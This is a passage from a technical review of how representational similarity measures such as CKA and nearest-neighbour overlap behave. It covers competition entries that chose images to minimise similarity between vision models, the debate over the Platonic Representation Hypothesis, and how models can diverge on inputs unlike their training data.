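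They then searched these candidates for the set that gave the lowest similarity between models, using 25 models as stand-ins for the full collection. They kept the 5,000 images that the stand-ins represented most differently, started with the top 200, and repeatedly added the image that lowered average CKA the most. Next they ran 200,000 steps of simulated annealing, a search that tries random swaps and occasionally accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck. In a final round, they kept only swaps that lowered average CKA.

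The resulting set scored 0.554, so the average CKA across the full collection was about 0.45. It was first on the leaderboard in late February 2026, just ahead of an entry at 0.550. The Red Team track received 90 attempts, according to Re-Align. An earlier version of the winning entry used only 11 stand-in models, all processing images at the same resolution. It reached a lower CKA on its own stand-ins than the final version did (0.416 against 0.441) but a higher one on the full collection (0.453 against 0.446), so its search had partly adapted to the particular models it used.

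### Shared competence or shared representation

The winners argue in *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) that when a probe set spans many categories, CKA measures shared competence at the task more than shared representation. They also cite their winning entry in the other track, Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*. They had expected vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, to be the most alike, but small convolutional networks were more alike, with an average CKA of 0.759, compared with 0.556 for the competition's baseline set. Their explanation is that small models lack the capacity to develop representations of their own, so they rely on the category differences that any competent classifier must capture. They did not vary capacity while holding the design fixed, so this remains a plausible guess.

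The dog result alone cannot support the broad conclusion, because the team both restricted the images to canids and searched for the canids that lowered CKA most. They report no score for randomly chosen dogs, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the restriction from the effect of the search.

Another entry, Re-Align's *Self-Supervised Divergent Embeddings (SSDE) for Divergence-Driven Stimulus Selection* (2026), had no category restriction and suggests that the search matters a great deal. Taking the 1,000 images with the highest disagreement scores gave 0.478. Penalising images whose patterns of disagreement were too alike raised this to 0.510, and learning a better representation of those patterns raised it to 0.541. These changes in the selection method moved the score by more than 0.06. The best set, with 700 images from ObjectNet and 300 from ImageNet, scored 0.545, which is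 within 0.01 of the score for the dogs.

It is unclear why this method worked so well, since its disagreement score compares activations from different models coordinate by coordinate, although their coordinates have no common meaning. The result still stands because the organisers scored the final set with CKA. This shows that low similarity doesn't require restricting the images to one broad category, but it doesn't refute the mechanism. The between-class term depends on how far apart the models place the categories, so a probe set can have many labels and still have a small $a$. Models may separate the objects in ObjectNet poorly because of the odd viewpoints.

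Using only dog images did not fully remove category differences either. *Dogs aren't Cars* describes this restriction as removing the categorical signal entirely, but it removes only coarse differences, such as those between dogs and cars. ImageNet treats each breed as a separate category, so its classifiers learn to tell a beagle from a poodle. Some of the remaining CKA of 0.45 could therefore come from agreement about breeds.

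Models that classify images well can still get a low similarity score. The Re-Align entry *Maximally Disagreeing Images CKA-Weighted Multi-Scale Divergence for Red Team Stimulus Selection* (2026) selected 20 models from the collection for their dissimilarity. Their average CKA was only 0.087 on 2,048 images from the ImageNet validation set, which covers all 1,000 categories. The figure is low partly because the team chose extreme cases and used a version of CKA that corrects for chance similarity. Resizing every image to the same resolution may also have disadvantaged some models. Even so, 0.087 is very low for models that can all classify such images. A classifier needs to separate the categories, but the differences between category averages don't have to account for most of the variance in its representations.

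The clearest evidence for the mechanism comes from scoring the same models on different sets of categories. *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, written for Re-Align's Blue Team track, compared several groups of 20 models on CIFAR-100 and on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories. One group scored 0.96 on Imagenette, 0.75 on CIFAR-100 and 0.68 on the competition's hidden images. The 0.96 is inflated because the team chose this group for its high Imagenette score. But a group chosen for its CIFAR-100 score also scored higher on Imagenette (0.86) than on CIFAR-100 (0.76), as did a group of transformers chosen by hand (0.76 and 0.59).

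This is what the formula for $a$ predicts when a probe set has fewer, more distinct categories. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of categories, because CIFAR-100 images are also much smaller and blurrier. The team also used only 500 images from each dataset. The evidence therefore supports the claim that distinct categories can raise CKA considerably, but it doesn't show that CKA over many categories mostly measures competence.

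Competence and representation also overlap. Where a model places dogs relative to cars is part of its representation, so two models that agree about it do share something. The winning Red Team recommends probe sets with a single broad category, so that coarse differences can't dominate the score. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) recommends as diverse a dataset as possible, ideally with both natural images and controlled ones that separate features which usually occur together, plus a test on held-out categories. A single broad category is better for testing whether models share finer detail, and a diverse set is better for testing how general their agreement is.

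A lower score on unfamiliar inputs can therefore have at least two causes. The models may represent individual inputs less consistently, or the new dataset may have less category structure that both models capture. For example, if CKA drops from photographs of everyday objects to photographs of aircraft, we can't tell from the drop alone which of these caused it.

### Similarity already present in the images

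Models can also score as similar because their early layers, even before training, keep images with similar pixels close together. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with 20 CIFAR-10 images in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two effectively random networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained one. The first layers of the two noisy networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10.

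Their correction removes the part of each Gram matrix that the raw images can predict. Let $K^0$ be the Gram matrix of the images themselves, computed from their pixels. The corrected matrix is

$$\tilde K=K-\alpha K^0,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\langle K^0,K\rangle}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the one that leaves the smallest remainder. Since the remainder may no longer be a valid Gram matrix, they discard its negative eigenvalues and rescale it before computing CKA. The correction lowered the score of the random pair to 0.43 and that of the trained pair to 0.72, which put the two pairs in the expected order.

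In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of eight successive blocks of layers, they checked whether these pairs scored higher than pairs of random networks. In the third and fourth blocks, ordinary CKA identified none of the trained pairs, while corrected CKA identified all of them. Beyond the fourth block, neither version identified any.

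The correction also made comparisons more consistent when the images changed. Cui and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a network's weights and then checked, across 19 types of image distortion, whether the less noisy copies reliably scored as more similar to the original. They did in 18% of cases with ordinary CKA and 29% with corrected CKA. When similarity on ordinary images was used to predict differences in accuracy on distorted ones, the correction raised the rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

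Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the images' structure simply adds to the structure the network creates, and that this assumption may fail in deeper layers. Subtracting pixel similarity is also unlikely to remove most of the between-class term, because the network learns differences between categories that pixel similarity captures poorly. For example, the pixels of a brown dog on grass may have more in common with those of a brown horse on grass than with those of a white dog on snow.

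### When one group or one image moves

Category structure raises CKA only if both models have it. If one model moves a whole group of inputs away from the rest and the other doesn't, the first gains a large between-group term that the second lacks, and the score falls. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far. They compared a set of centred representations with a copy in which a group $S$ stays in place and all the other points move a distance $d$ in one direction. As $d$ grows,

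$$\mathrm{CKA}\;\to\;\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar x_S\rVert^2}{V}\cdot\sqrt{D},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of points in $S$, $\bar x_S$ is their original average, and $V$ and $D$ are as before. Because CKA ignores a constant shift, moving all the other points away from $S$ is equivalent to moving $S$ away from them.

The group can be a single image. With 10,000 images, an outlier of typical length and $D=100$, the limit is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 images have the same positions relative to one another in both sets. But the outlier's contribution matches that of all the other images combined only when it has moved about 32 times the typical length of a representation, at which point CKA is about 0.7. If a random tenth of the images move together, a distance of about one typical length has the same effect. A shift of a whole category is therefore a much more realistic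 cause of a low score than one extreme image.

Davari and colleagues tested both cases on 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, using the last layer before the output of a nine-layer classifier. They moved the representations of one category in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between categories. A single linear classifier could still sort both the original and altered representations with more than 90% accuracy, but the CKA between them quickly fell towards zero. Moving the representation of a single image also produced a low score, but it had to be moved much farther.

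A shift like this can also raise the score. In another experiment, they trained a classifier to increase the CKA between all of its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. The training didn't specify how to raise the score, but in the last hidden layer, the network had moved part of one category far away from everything else.

These are constructed cases, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications. But they cite earlier work on large networks in which a few dominant inputs accounted for high CKA between the later layers. Ciernik and colleagues found that CKA between six models was stable across 500 random samples of ImageNet. This suggests that no single image controlled the score, because it would then have jumped depending on whether a sample included that image. An unfamiliar dataset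 could still contain images that do control the score.

Measures that use only the order of distances are less vulnerable. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) derives limits on how much such measures can change when some points move, and these limits depend on the share of points that move, not on how far they move. Categories can still raise these scores because two models that separate dogs from cars will usually both place a dog closer to another dog than to a car.

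### Equivalent models that score as different

CKA can also be low between models that encode exactly the same information. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows how this happens when the inputs have a symmetry, meaning a transformation such as rotation that leaves their distribution unchanged.

In their simplest example, the inputs are directions on a circle and the model has four units, whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. A unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. If the probe set contains the directions 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and the units prefer these same directions, each input activates one unit, and the inner product between the activations for any two inputs is zero. If all the preferred directions turn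 by 45 degrees, each input activates two units equally, neighbouring inputs share a unit, and the inner product between their activations is 0.5. CKA between the two versions is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82, even though a linear readout can recover every direction perfectly from either one.

The effect also appears in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Networks with different random starts developed different preferred angles. CKA between two networks fell steadily as the offset between their preferred angles grew, with a correlation of −0.91. A network's preferred angles had almost no relation to how well it reconstructed the images.

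Correcting for pixel similarity doesn't help here. Turning the preferred directions doesn't change the raw images' Gram matrix or the coefficient $\alpha$, so Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth conclude that the correction subtracts the same matrix from both models and doesn't change their difference. Adding units does help if each still responds to half the circle. In the simple example, the inner product between neighbouring inputs, relative to their lengths, can vary by 0.5 with four units but only by about 0.02 with 16. If the units respond to narrower ranges, the variation can remain large even with many units.

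The choice of probe inputs can hide or exaggerate this difference. In the four-unit model, the inner product between two inputs that activate the same units depends only on the angle between them, so rotating the preferred directions doesn't change it until an input starts to activate a different unit. Two inputs that activate different units can reveal the change. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that the Gram matrices of three standard pretrained vision models changed with the starting angle of a series of rotated images. They do not claim that these differences are irrelevant to what the models do. Object recognition isn't fully symmetric under rotation, since photographs usually show things the right way up, so representing an upside-down dog differently may be useful.

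## How finely the inputs are compared

Two models can match on which inputs are closest together in a small probe set but differ in a larger set from the same source, even if the inputs are just as familiar. The larger set contains inputs that are closer to each other, so picking out the closest ones requires finer distinctions. Much of the dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about whether models share these finer distinctions.

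### The original evidence

In 2024, Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and the language models the captions. For each pair of models, they computed mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, with $k=10$, between every vision layer and every language layer, and kept the highest value.

Overlap between vision and language models was higher when the language model predicted text better and when the vision model was stronger. But the highest scores were only about 0.16, compared with 0.01 expected by chance, so even these pairs of models shared fewer than two of an input's ten neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 reflected noise or major differences.

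The theoretical argument for convergence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" assumes that a picture and its caption carry the same information, which is rarely true. The paper predicted that the overlap between vision and language models' nearest neighbors would rise as captions became more detailed, and it did in a test that varied caption length for a set of densely described images.

### Agreement for lack of closer alternatives

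A small probe set can make two models look alike because it lacks inputs that would reveal their differences. Suppose a vision model and a language model both place cars far from dogs, but distances among cars depend mostly on pose in the vision model and on make in the language model. The table gives invented distances from one captioned photograph of a car to four candidates.

| Candidate | Distance in the vision model | Distance in the language model |
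|---|---|---|
| Another car | 3 | 4 |
| A dog | 10 | 10 |
| A car in the same pose | 1 | 5 |
| A car of the same make | 5 | 1 |

If the set contains only the first two candidates, "another car" is the nearest neighbour in both models and the overlap at $k=1$ is 1. Adding the last two candidates doesn't change any existing distance, but in one model the nearest neighbour is now the car in the same pose, and in the other it is the car of the same make, so the overlap falls to 0. The overlap is 0.5 at $k=2$ and 1 at $k=3$, where both neighbourhoods consist of the three cars.

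The same thing happens with many inputs. Imagine two models that sort $n$ inputs into the same $C$ equal categories but arrange the members of each category independently. Each input shares its category with $n/C-1$ others, so the expected overlap is

$$\frac{k}{n/C-1}$$

as long as $k$ is no larger than the denominator. With 100 categories, 1,000 inputs and $k=9$, the overlap is 1. With a million inputs it is 0.0009, and it returns to 1 if $k$ grows to 9,999.

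### From a thousand candidates to 15 million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues ran this test on real models in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and enlarged the set of candidate neighbours, first to a million pairs from the same Wikipedia collection and then to 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. They mainly compared DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, with the language model OpenLLaMA.

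At $k=10$, the overlap fell from 0.135 with the original candidates to 0.008 with 15 million, and at $k=1$ it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When $k$ was set to 1% of the number of candidates, the overlap stayed about the same. Adding a million candidates gave queries closer neighbours, raising the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA.

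Koepke and colleagues report that overlap between models of the same modality at most halved as the set grew, while vision-language overlap at $k=1$ fell by a factor of 50, so the measure itself does not force such a collapse. At $k=1$, overlap stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. High overlap is easier for models from one family because they share most of their training recipe. But overlap between DINOv2 and CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions, also fell much less than overlap for the vision-language pair.

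They also tested other explanations, but the overlap still fell when they reselected the best layers at each size, replaced the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words, or used larger models and models from other families. It also fell for video and audio paired with text, although those tests stopped at 100,000 candidates.

An overlap of 0.008 is tiny, but with 15 million candidates it is about 12,000 times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues reply that beating chance is not the issue, because identical representations would agree at every scale. That is a valid objection to full convergence, but the real pair must still agree on some distinctions finer than broad categories. Its overlap fell by a factor of 17 as the candidate set grew, whereas the overlap between the two imaginary models that share only 100 broad categories would have fallen by a factor of nearly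 15,000. It is hard to tell how much finer agreement there is, because most of the matching nearest neighbours in the largest sets were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

The move to LAION also changed the source of the candidates as well as their number. Shi, Han and colleagues avoided this problem in *From Plato to Aristotle* by using nested sets of 256 to 16,384 images from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. At $k=10$, the median overlap of 15 vision-language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Their fitted slopes imply that, over this 64-fold growth, vision-language pairs kept about 9% of their initial overlap, pairs of vision models kept 42%, and pairs of language models that differed only in their random seed kept 96%. Chance overlap fell to under 2% of its initial value. This is the cleanest evidence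 that agreement can fall sharply without any change of distribution, even between two vision models.

The link between capability and overlap also depends on scale. Koepke and colleagues found that with a million Wikipedia candidates and $k=10$, stronger language models no longer agreed noticeably better with DINOv2 than weaker ones. The trend returned when $k$ was 1% of the set.

Even at the original scale, the trend has weakened for newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs and extended the line fitted to the 2024 models. When they measured capability with four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the average of those models did. Its predictions were somewhat better when they measured capability by text prediction or common-sense sentence completion. The levelling-off appeared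 with all four sizes of DINOv2, which is evidence against the vision model being the limiting factor.

### What images and captions agree about

Koepke and colleagues generated captions for ImageNet's validation photographs and compared DINOv2 with 12 language models to find out what kind of structure the two modalities share. They used the similarity between pairs of vision models on the same photographs as a ceiling. Vision-language CKA reached 83–92% of the ceiling, but RSA reached only 51–58%.

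CKA is higher because it depends mostly on a few directions. It can be written as

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sum_{i,j}\hat\lambda_i^A\,\hat\lambda_j^B\,(u_i^{\top}v_j)^2,$$

where $u_i$ lists the probe inputs' positions along model A's $i$-th principal direction, scaled to length one, and $v_j$ does the same for model B. The weight $\hat\lambda_i$ is the variance along a direction divided by the square root of the sum of all squared variances. Suppose both models have three directions with 10% of the variance each and 70 directions with 1% each. If all the directions match, the first three contribute $0.03/0.037$, or 81%, of the CKA, although they carry only 30% of the variance.

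The real models were close to this example. In DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the top three directions accounted for 27% and 31% of the variance but 80% of the weight in CKA. With only these directions, RSA between the two models was 0.75. Adding all the others lowered it to 0.55, while CKA changed by 0.01. Adding them also brought each model's distances steadily closer to those in its own full representation, so the other directions were not noise. Each model therefore has consistent fine structure that the other doesn't match. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the procedure with two vision models or two language models, RSA dropped by at most 0.02.

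The results for ImageNet's classes are harder to interpret. When Koepke and colleagues replaced each class with its average, which leaves only between-class structure, vision-language RSA was 0.79. That is 84% of the ceiling, which is the RSA of 0.94 between the least similar pair of vision models. When they computed RSA separately within each class, it reached 77–85% of the ceiling for that comparison. They conclude that the modalities share coarse structure and differ most in fine structure, but the two percentages are similar and are relative to different ceilings, so they don't settle where the disagreement is greatest.

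The experiment with directions supports their conclusion better. Across the 12 language models, adding the remaining directions lowered RSA by 0.10 to 0.25 for individual photographs but only by 0.05 to 0.08 for class averages. Most of the lost agreement therefore involves how individual photographs differ from their class average. Longer captions raised agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing description can't easily explain the whole gap.

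### Correcting the trend for chance

Another objection to the original evidence is that larger models can score as more similar by chance. Gröger and colleagues applied their shuffling correction to 204 vision-language pairs on the same 1,024 Wikipedia examples. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For an unbiased version of CKA, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01, but for neighbour overlap it fell only from 0.85 to 0.84.

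The correction removed most of the evidence that CKA rises with capability, but all 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. A form of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs of inputs scored near 1 before the correction and near 0 after it. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

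Koepke and colleagues object that these neighbourhoods are not very local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the set, and overlap also persists at that scale in much larger sets. Overlap in the finer comparison remains low after correcting for chance, since the correction changes it by at most 0.009 at any size. The Aristotelian hypothesis therefore has good support at the 1% scale and much weaker support below it.

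In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute that the agreement is only local. For each model, they connected all $n$ inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that joins them with the smallest total distance. The share of links common to two models' trees generally grew with model size, even after correction for chance.

They then gave each shared link a weight that depended on how well the models agreed about its length:

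$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\ln d_A-\ln d_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the link's lengths after scaling each model's distances to a common range. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 with $\tau=1$ but only about 0.00007 with $\tau=0.01$. As $\tau$ shrank, the similarity fell and its growth with model size flattened, and the same happened for neighbour overlap. You and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, at both local and global scales, but much less on distances.

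The evidence from spanning trees is mostly local. Each tree links every input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared between vision and language models. The measure therefore largely repeats neighbour overlap at $k=1$. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all model pairs, but the match rate showed no clear trend with model size.

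### Which kinds of agreement imply others

Shi and colleagues argue that much of the dispute comes from comparing criteria of different strength. If two models agree exactly on all distances, apart from a common scale factor, they also agree on the order of those distances. They then rank each input's neighbours the same way, and so have the same $k$ nearest neighbours. None of these implications works in reverse. Under the Platonic hypothesis, models converge on the strongest of these criteria, but the main evidence for it is partial agreement on one of the weaker ones.

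The implications hold only for exact agreement. A CKA of 0.9 doesn't guarantee high neighbour overlap, because the few directions that dominate CKA may not determine which of many similar inputs is nearest. This is why vision and language models can come close to the CKA ceiling and still share almost no close neighbours in a dense set.

Two models could also rank all distances in the same order but stretch them differently. Shi and colleagues prove that some pairs of training objectives have this effect in a simplified setting. Real vision and language models differ in the order too. After the researchers matched the distances with the best straight-line fit, allowing any order-preserving curve typically explained only about 0.1% or less of the mismatch.

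Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse of overlap in large sets "at least partly" to a change of scale. Overlap falls when the second model replaces some of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours with other inputs. If the set grows while $k$ stays fixed, the nearest neighbours are closer to the input, and smaller disagreements between the models are enough to replace them. This is compatible with the findings of Koepke and colleagues, who also describe a larger set as a finer test. A change of scale can therefore lower overlap without any change in the models. However, pairs of language models that differ only in their seed lose almost no overlap under the same change, so the size of the fall still indicates how much two models disagree at short distances.

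Shi and colleagues also question whether correcting for chance really rules out global convergence. When the inputs of one model are shuffled, the expected CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1},$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the two models' effective numbers of directions. With 1,024 inputs, raising both from 50 to 200 raises the chance level from about 0.05 to 0.20. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 and a larger one 0.55, with thresholds equal to these chance levels. The calibrated scores are then 0.47 and 0.44, so the order reverses.

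The correction is reasonable for one pair of layers, but the studies report the best score among many pairs. Shi and colleagues found that the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold for the best score, even if other layers produced that score. Across four families of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA, 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1, and only 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families.

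Two of the families had only three sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. The two teams also got different results for the version of CKA that already corrects for chance. Gröger and colleagues found that its link with capability disappeared after the shuffling correction, whereas Shi and colleagues found that its trend changed by no more than 0.06 in any of their four families. This may be because Gröger and colleagues correlated scores with capability across families, while Shi and colleagues correlated them with size within each family.

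The result also depends on how the activations are prepared. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before computing similarity. Without clipping, the BLOOMZ trends halfway through the network reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Because so many choices can reverse the result, Shi and colleagues seem right that global convergence remains an open question.

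### Fine distinctions on unfamiliar inputs

A difference in scale can distort a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. With $k=10$, each neighbourhood covers 0.1% of a set of 10,000 familiar images but 2% of a set of 500 unfamiliar ones. If the slope that Shi and colleagues measured for pairs of vision models applied here, the smaller set would have nearly twice the overlap even if the models agreed equally well on both kinds of image. This bias would hide a real loss of similarity on the unfamiliar images.

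Setting $k$ to the same fraction of each set removes most of this effect when the sets come from one source. In the COCO experiment, scores for $k=100$ were within 4% of those for $k=10$ at the same $k/n$. But the nearest 1% in a set of retinal scans are far more alike than the nearest 1% in a set of everyday photographs. Koepke and colleagues also used a version of neighbour overlap that keeps a fixed radius around each query as candidates are added, which is better suited to comparisons across datasets.

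Models may agree even less on rare inputs. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy compared large language models with text-embedding models on common English words and found that the models' nearest neighbours overlapped more for more frequent words. They treat a representation as a sum of the input's attributes plus noise that grows as training examples become scarcer. If so, noise should matter most when many candidates have nearly the same attributes, since a small error can then change which one is nearest. The models had probably seen these words many times, so applying the result to unfamiliar inputs is an extrapolation.

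A coarse match on familiar inputs doesn't test finer distinctions, and those may be the only ones that matter on new inputs. For example, two models that both group medical scans together, away from cars and dogs, would agree well on a varied set of photographs. On a set of only retinal scans, they might still disagree about which diseased eyes to group together.

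## What training leaves undetermined outside the training data

Two models can match exactly on every input that resembles their training data and still represent other inputs differently. Training shapes a model only through the examples in the training set, so if some property never varies across those examples, the model's response to it depends on its random starting weights or other chance factors in training. A similarity score computed on training-like inputs can't detect the resulting differences between models, however many inputs the probe set contains.

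### A linear example

Suppose each input is four numbers, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and each model has two units. Model A represents an input as $(x_1,\;x_2+c\,x_3)$ and model B represents it as $(x_1,\;x_2+c\,x_4)$, where $c$ is a weight. In the training data, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are always zero. They could be two edge pixels that are black in every training photograph. On these inputs both models produce $(x_1,x_2)$, so CKA is 1 and every other similarity measure also gives a perfect score.

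Now suppose all four numbers vary independently with a variance of 1. Averaged over many inputs, $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ are both diagonal with entries 1 and $1+c^2$. The product $Y^{\top}X$ is the identity matrix, because the models share only $x_1$ and $x_2$. The score is therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2}{1+(1+c^2)^2}.$$

This is 0.4 for $c=1$ and about 0.08 for $c=2$, although the value of $c$ made no difference on the training data. The drop also depends on how much the new inputs vary in the unfamiliar directions. If $x_3$ and $x_4$ have variance $v$ instead of 1, $c^2$ becomes $c^2v$ in the formula, so with $c=1$ and $v=0.1$, CKA is still 0.90.

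An alignment map fitted on the training data also fails on the new inputs. The best map from A to B on the training data is the identity, which fits perfectly, but on the new inputs it predicts $x_2+c\,x_3$ where model B has $x_2+c\,x_4$. The error has variance $2c^2$, while model B's representations have total variance $2+c^2$. For $c=1$, the map explains a third of the variance. For $c=2$, $R^2$ is −0.33, so the map does worse than predicting model B's average for every input.

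Refitting the map on the new inputs raises $R^2$ only to 0.5 for $c=1$ and 0.2 for $c=2$. If the four numbers are independent and normally distributed, no linear or nonlinear map can do better, because model A's representation contains no information about $x_4$.

### Weights that gradient descent never changes

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. For a first-layer weight $w_j$ that multiplies input $x_j$, the nudge is proportional to

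$$-\sum_n \delta_n\,x_{nj},$$

where $x_{nj}$ is the value of $x_j$ in training example $n$ and $\delta_n$ is the error signal that reaches the unit for that example. If $x_j$ is zero in every example, the sum is zero and the weight never moves. In the linear example, the models keep whatever value of $c$ they started with.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, derived how the weights of a one-layer linear network change during training. With noise-free labels, the gap between a learned weight and its correct value after training time $t$ is the initial gap multiplied by $e^{-\lambda t/\tau}$. Here $\lambda$ measures how much the training inputs vary along that weight's direction, and $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. When $\lambda$ is zero, the factor stays at 1, so the gap never shrinks. Advani and Saxe call these directions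 a frozen subspace. The network does learn along directions where $\lambda$ is small but non-zero, but if $\lambda$ is a hundred times smaller, learning takes a hundred times as long. Two models could therefore also keep differences along directions in which the training inputs vary only slightly.

Inputs from the training distribution can also vary along frozen directions. A training set of 500 examples with 1,000 input dimensions leaves at least 500 directions unobserved, even if the underlying distribution varies along all of them. New inputs from that distribution would then reveal differences between the models. More data removes these frozen directions, but not those in the linear example, where the training distribution itself doesn't vary along them.

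Two models can avoid ending up with large frozen weights if both start with weights close to zero, because the frozen ones stay close to zero. Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks every weight, also removes them, because the training error does not counteract the shrinking. *Minnorm training* (2018) demonstrates a related method on three-layer linear networks with 300 hidden units, trained on 150 examples. Plain gradient descent left the frozen weights unchanged. The new algorithm, which favours small weights, shrank them until the network performed as well as one whose frozen weights the researchers had removed by hand.

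If $c$ shrinks to zero in both models of the linear example, both represent every input as $(x_1,x_2)$ and CKA is 1 everywhere. The example therefore shows only that models can diverge outside the training data, and the size of the effect in a large modern network has to be measured. The late-layer divergence on sketches and silhouettes described earlier is consistent with leftover differences, but it doesn't show that frozen weights were the cause.

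### Which linear networks must agree

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) described every way a linear network with one hidden layer can reach the lowest possible training error. Such a network computes $W_2W_1x$ and represents an input $x$ as $W_1x$. Their main assumptions are a standard error measure, such as squared error, and a hidden layer at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. They assume nothing about the structure of the training data or the learning algorithm.

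They divide the possible directions of variation in the input into relevant ones, which the task needs, irrelevant ones, which vary in training but don't help with the task, and unobserved ones. The first-layer weights then have the form

$$W_1=\text{(relevant part)}+\Gamma_1P_i+\Gamma_2P_u,$$

where $P_i$ picks out the irrelevant directions and $P_u$ the unobserved ones. The matrix $\Gamma_2$ is completely free, and $\Gamma_1$ is nearly so. Changing $\Gamma_1$ changes the representations of the training inputs, but the second layer can cancel the effect on the outputs. Two networks can therefore give identical answers on the training data and have a low CKA there. Changing $\Gamma_2$ affects neither the outputs nor the representations on the training data. The weight $c$ in the linear example is an entry of $\Gamma_2$.

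The freedom shrinks if the network must also minimize certain quantities. Braun and colleagues' formulas imply the following for two networks of the same kind that fit the same data.

| What the network keeps smallest | Same outputs on all inputs | Same Gram matrix on training inputs | Same Gram matrix on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond training error | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
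| The combined map $W_2W_1$ | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Training representations and second-layer weights | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Weights in both layers | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |

In the last row, the two networks differ only by a rotation of the hidden layer, so CKA is 1 on any probe set. The third row shows why measuring similarity only on familiar inputs can mislead. The networks in that row must have a CKA of 1 on the training data, but they can still disagree on any new input. Braun and colleagues proved that these are exactly the networks that best withstand random noise in their weights.

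Braun and colleagues also found that good performance on a second dataset does not force networks to have similar representations. A network can represent the original data in almost any form and still reach the lowest error on the second dataset that its training allows. They conclude that those representations carry no information about performance on the second dataset.

That conclusion applies only to inputs that vary along unobserved directions. If a new input is a weighted sum of training inputs, a linear network's outputs on those training inputs determine its output on the new one, even if the new input is far more extreme than anything in training. This does not hold for nonlinear networks, whose output on a weighted sum of inputs need not equal the same weighted sum of their outputs on each input.

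The researchers also tested the mechanism in nonlinear networks with 1,024 hidden units that classify handwritten digits. To some copies, they added first-layer weights along directions absent from the training images. This left the representations of the training images unchanged and did not raise the error on clean test images. When the researchers added noise to the test images, these copies made more errors than the original networks. Other modifications, which preserved the network's outputs on every possible input, did not increase errors on the noisy images. The experiment shows that ordinary tests can miss the extra weights, but it does not show how often training produces them, because the researchers inserted them.

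### Features that coincide in training

If two properties vary in the training data but always vary together, training can leave undetermined which one a model represents. Suppose every training photograph of a boat shows water and no other photograph does. Let $s$ record whether there is a boat and $t$ whether there is water. One model could have a unit that responds to $s$ and another a unit that responds to $t$, and the two units would be perfectly correlated on these photographs. On a probe set that includes boats on trailers and empty lakes, the correlation could fall to zero, which would lower CKA.

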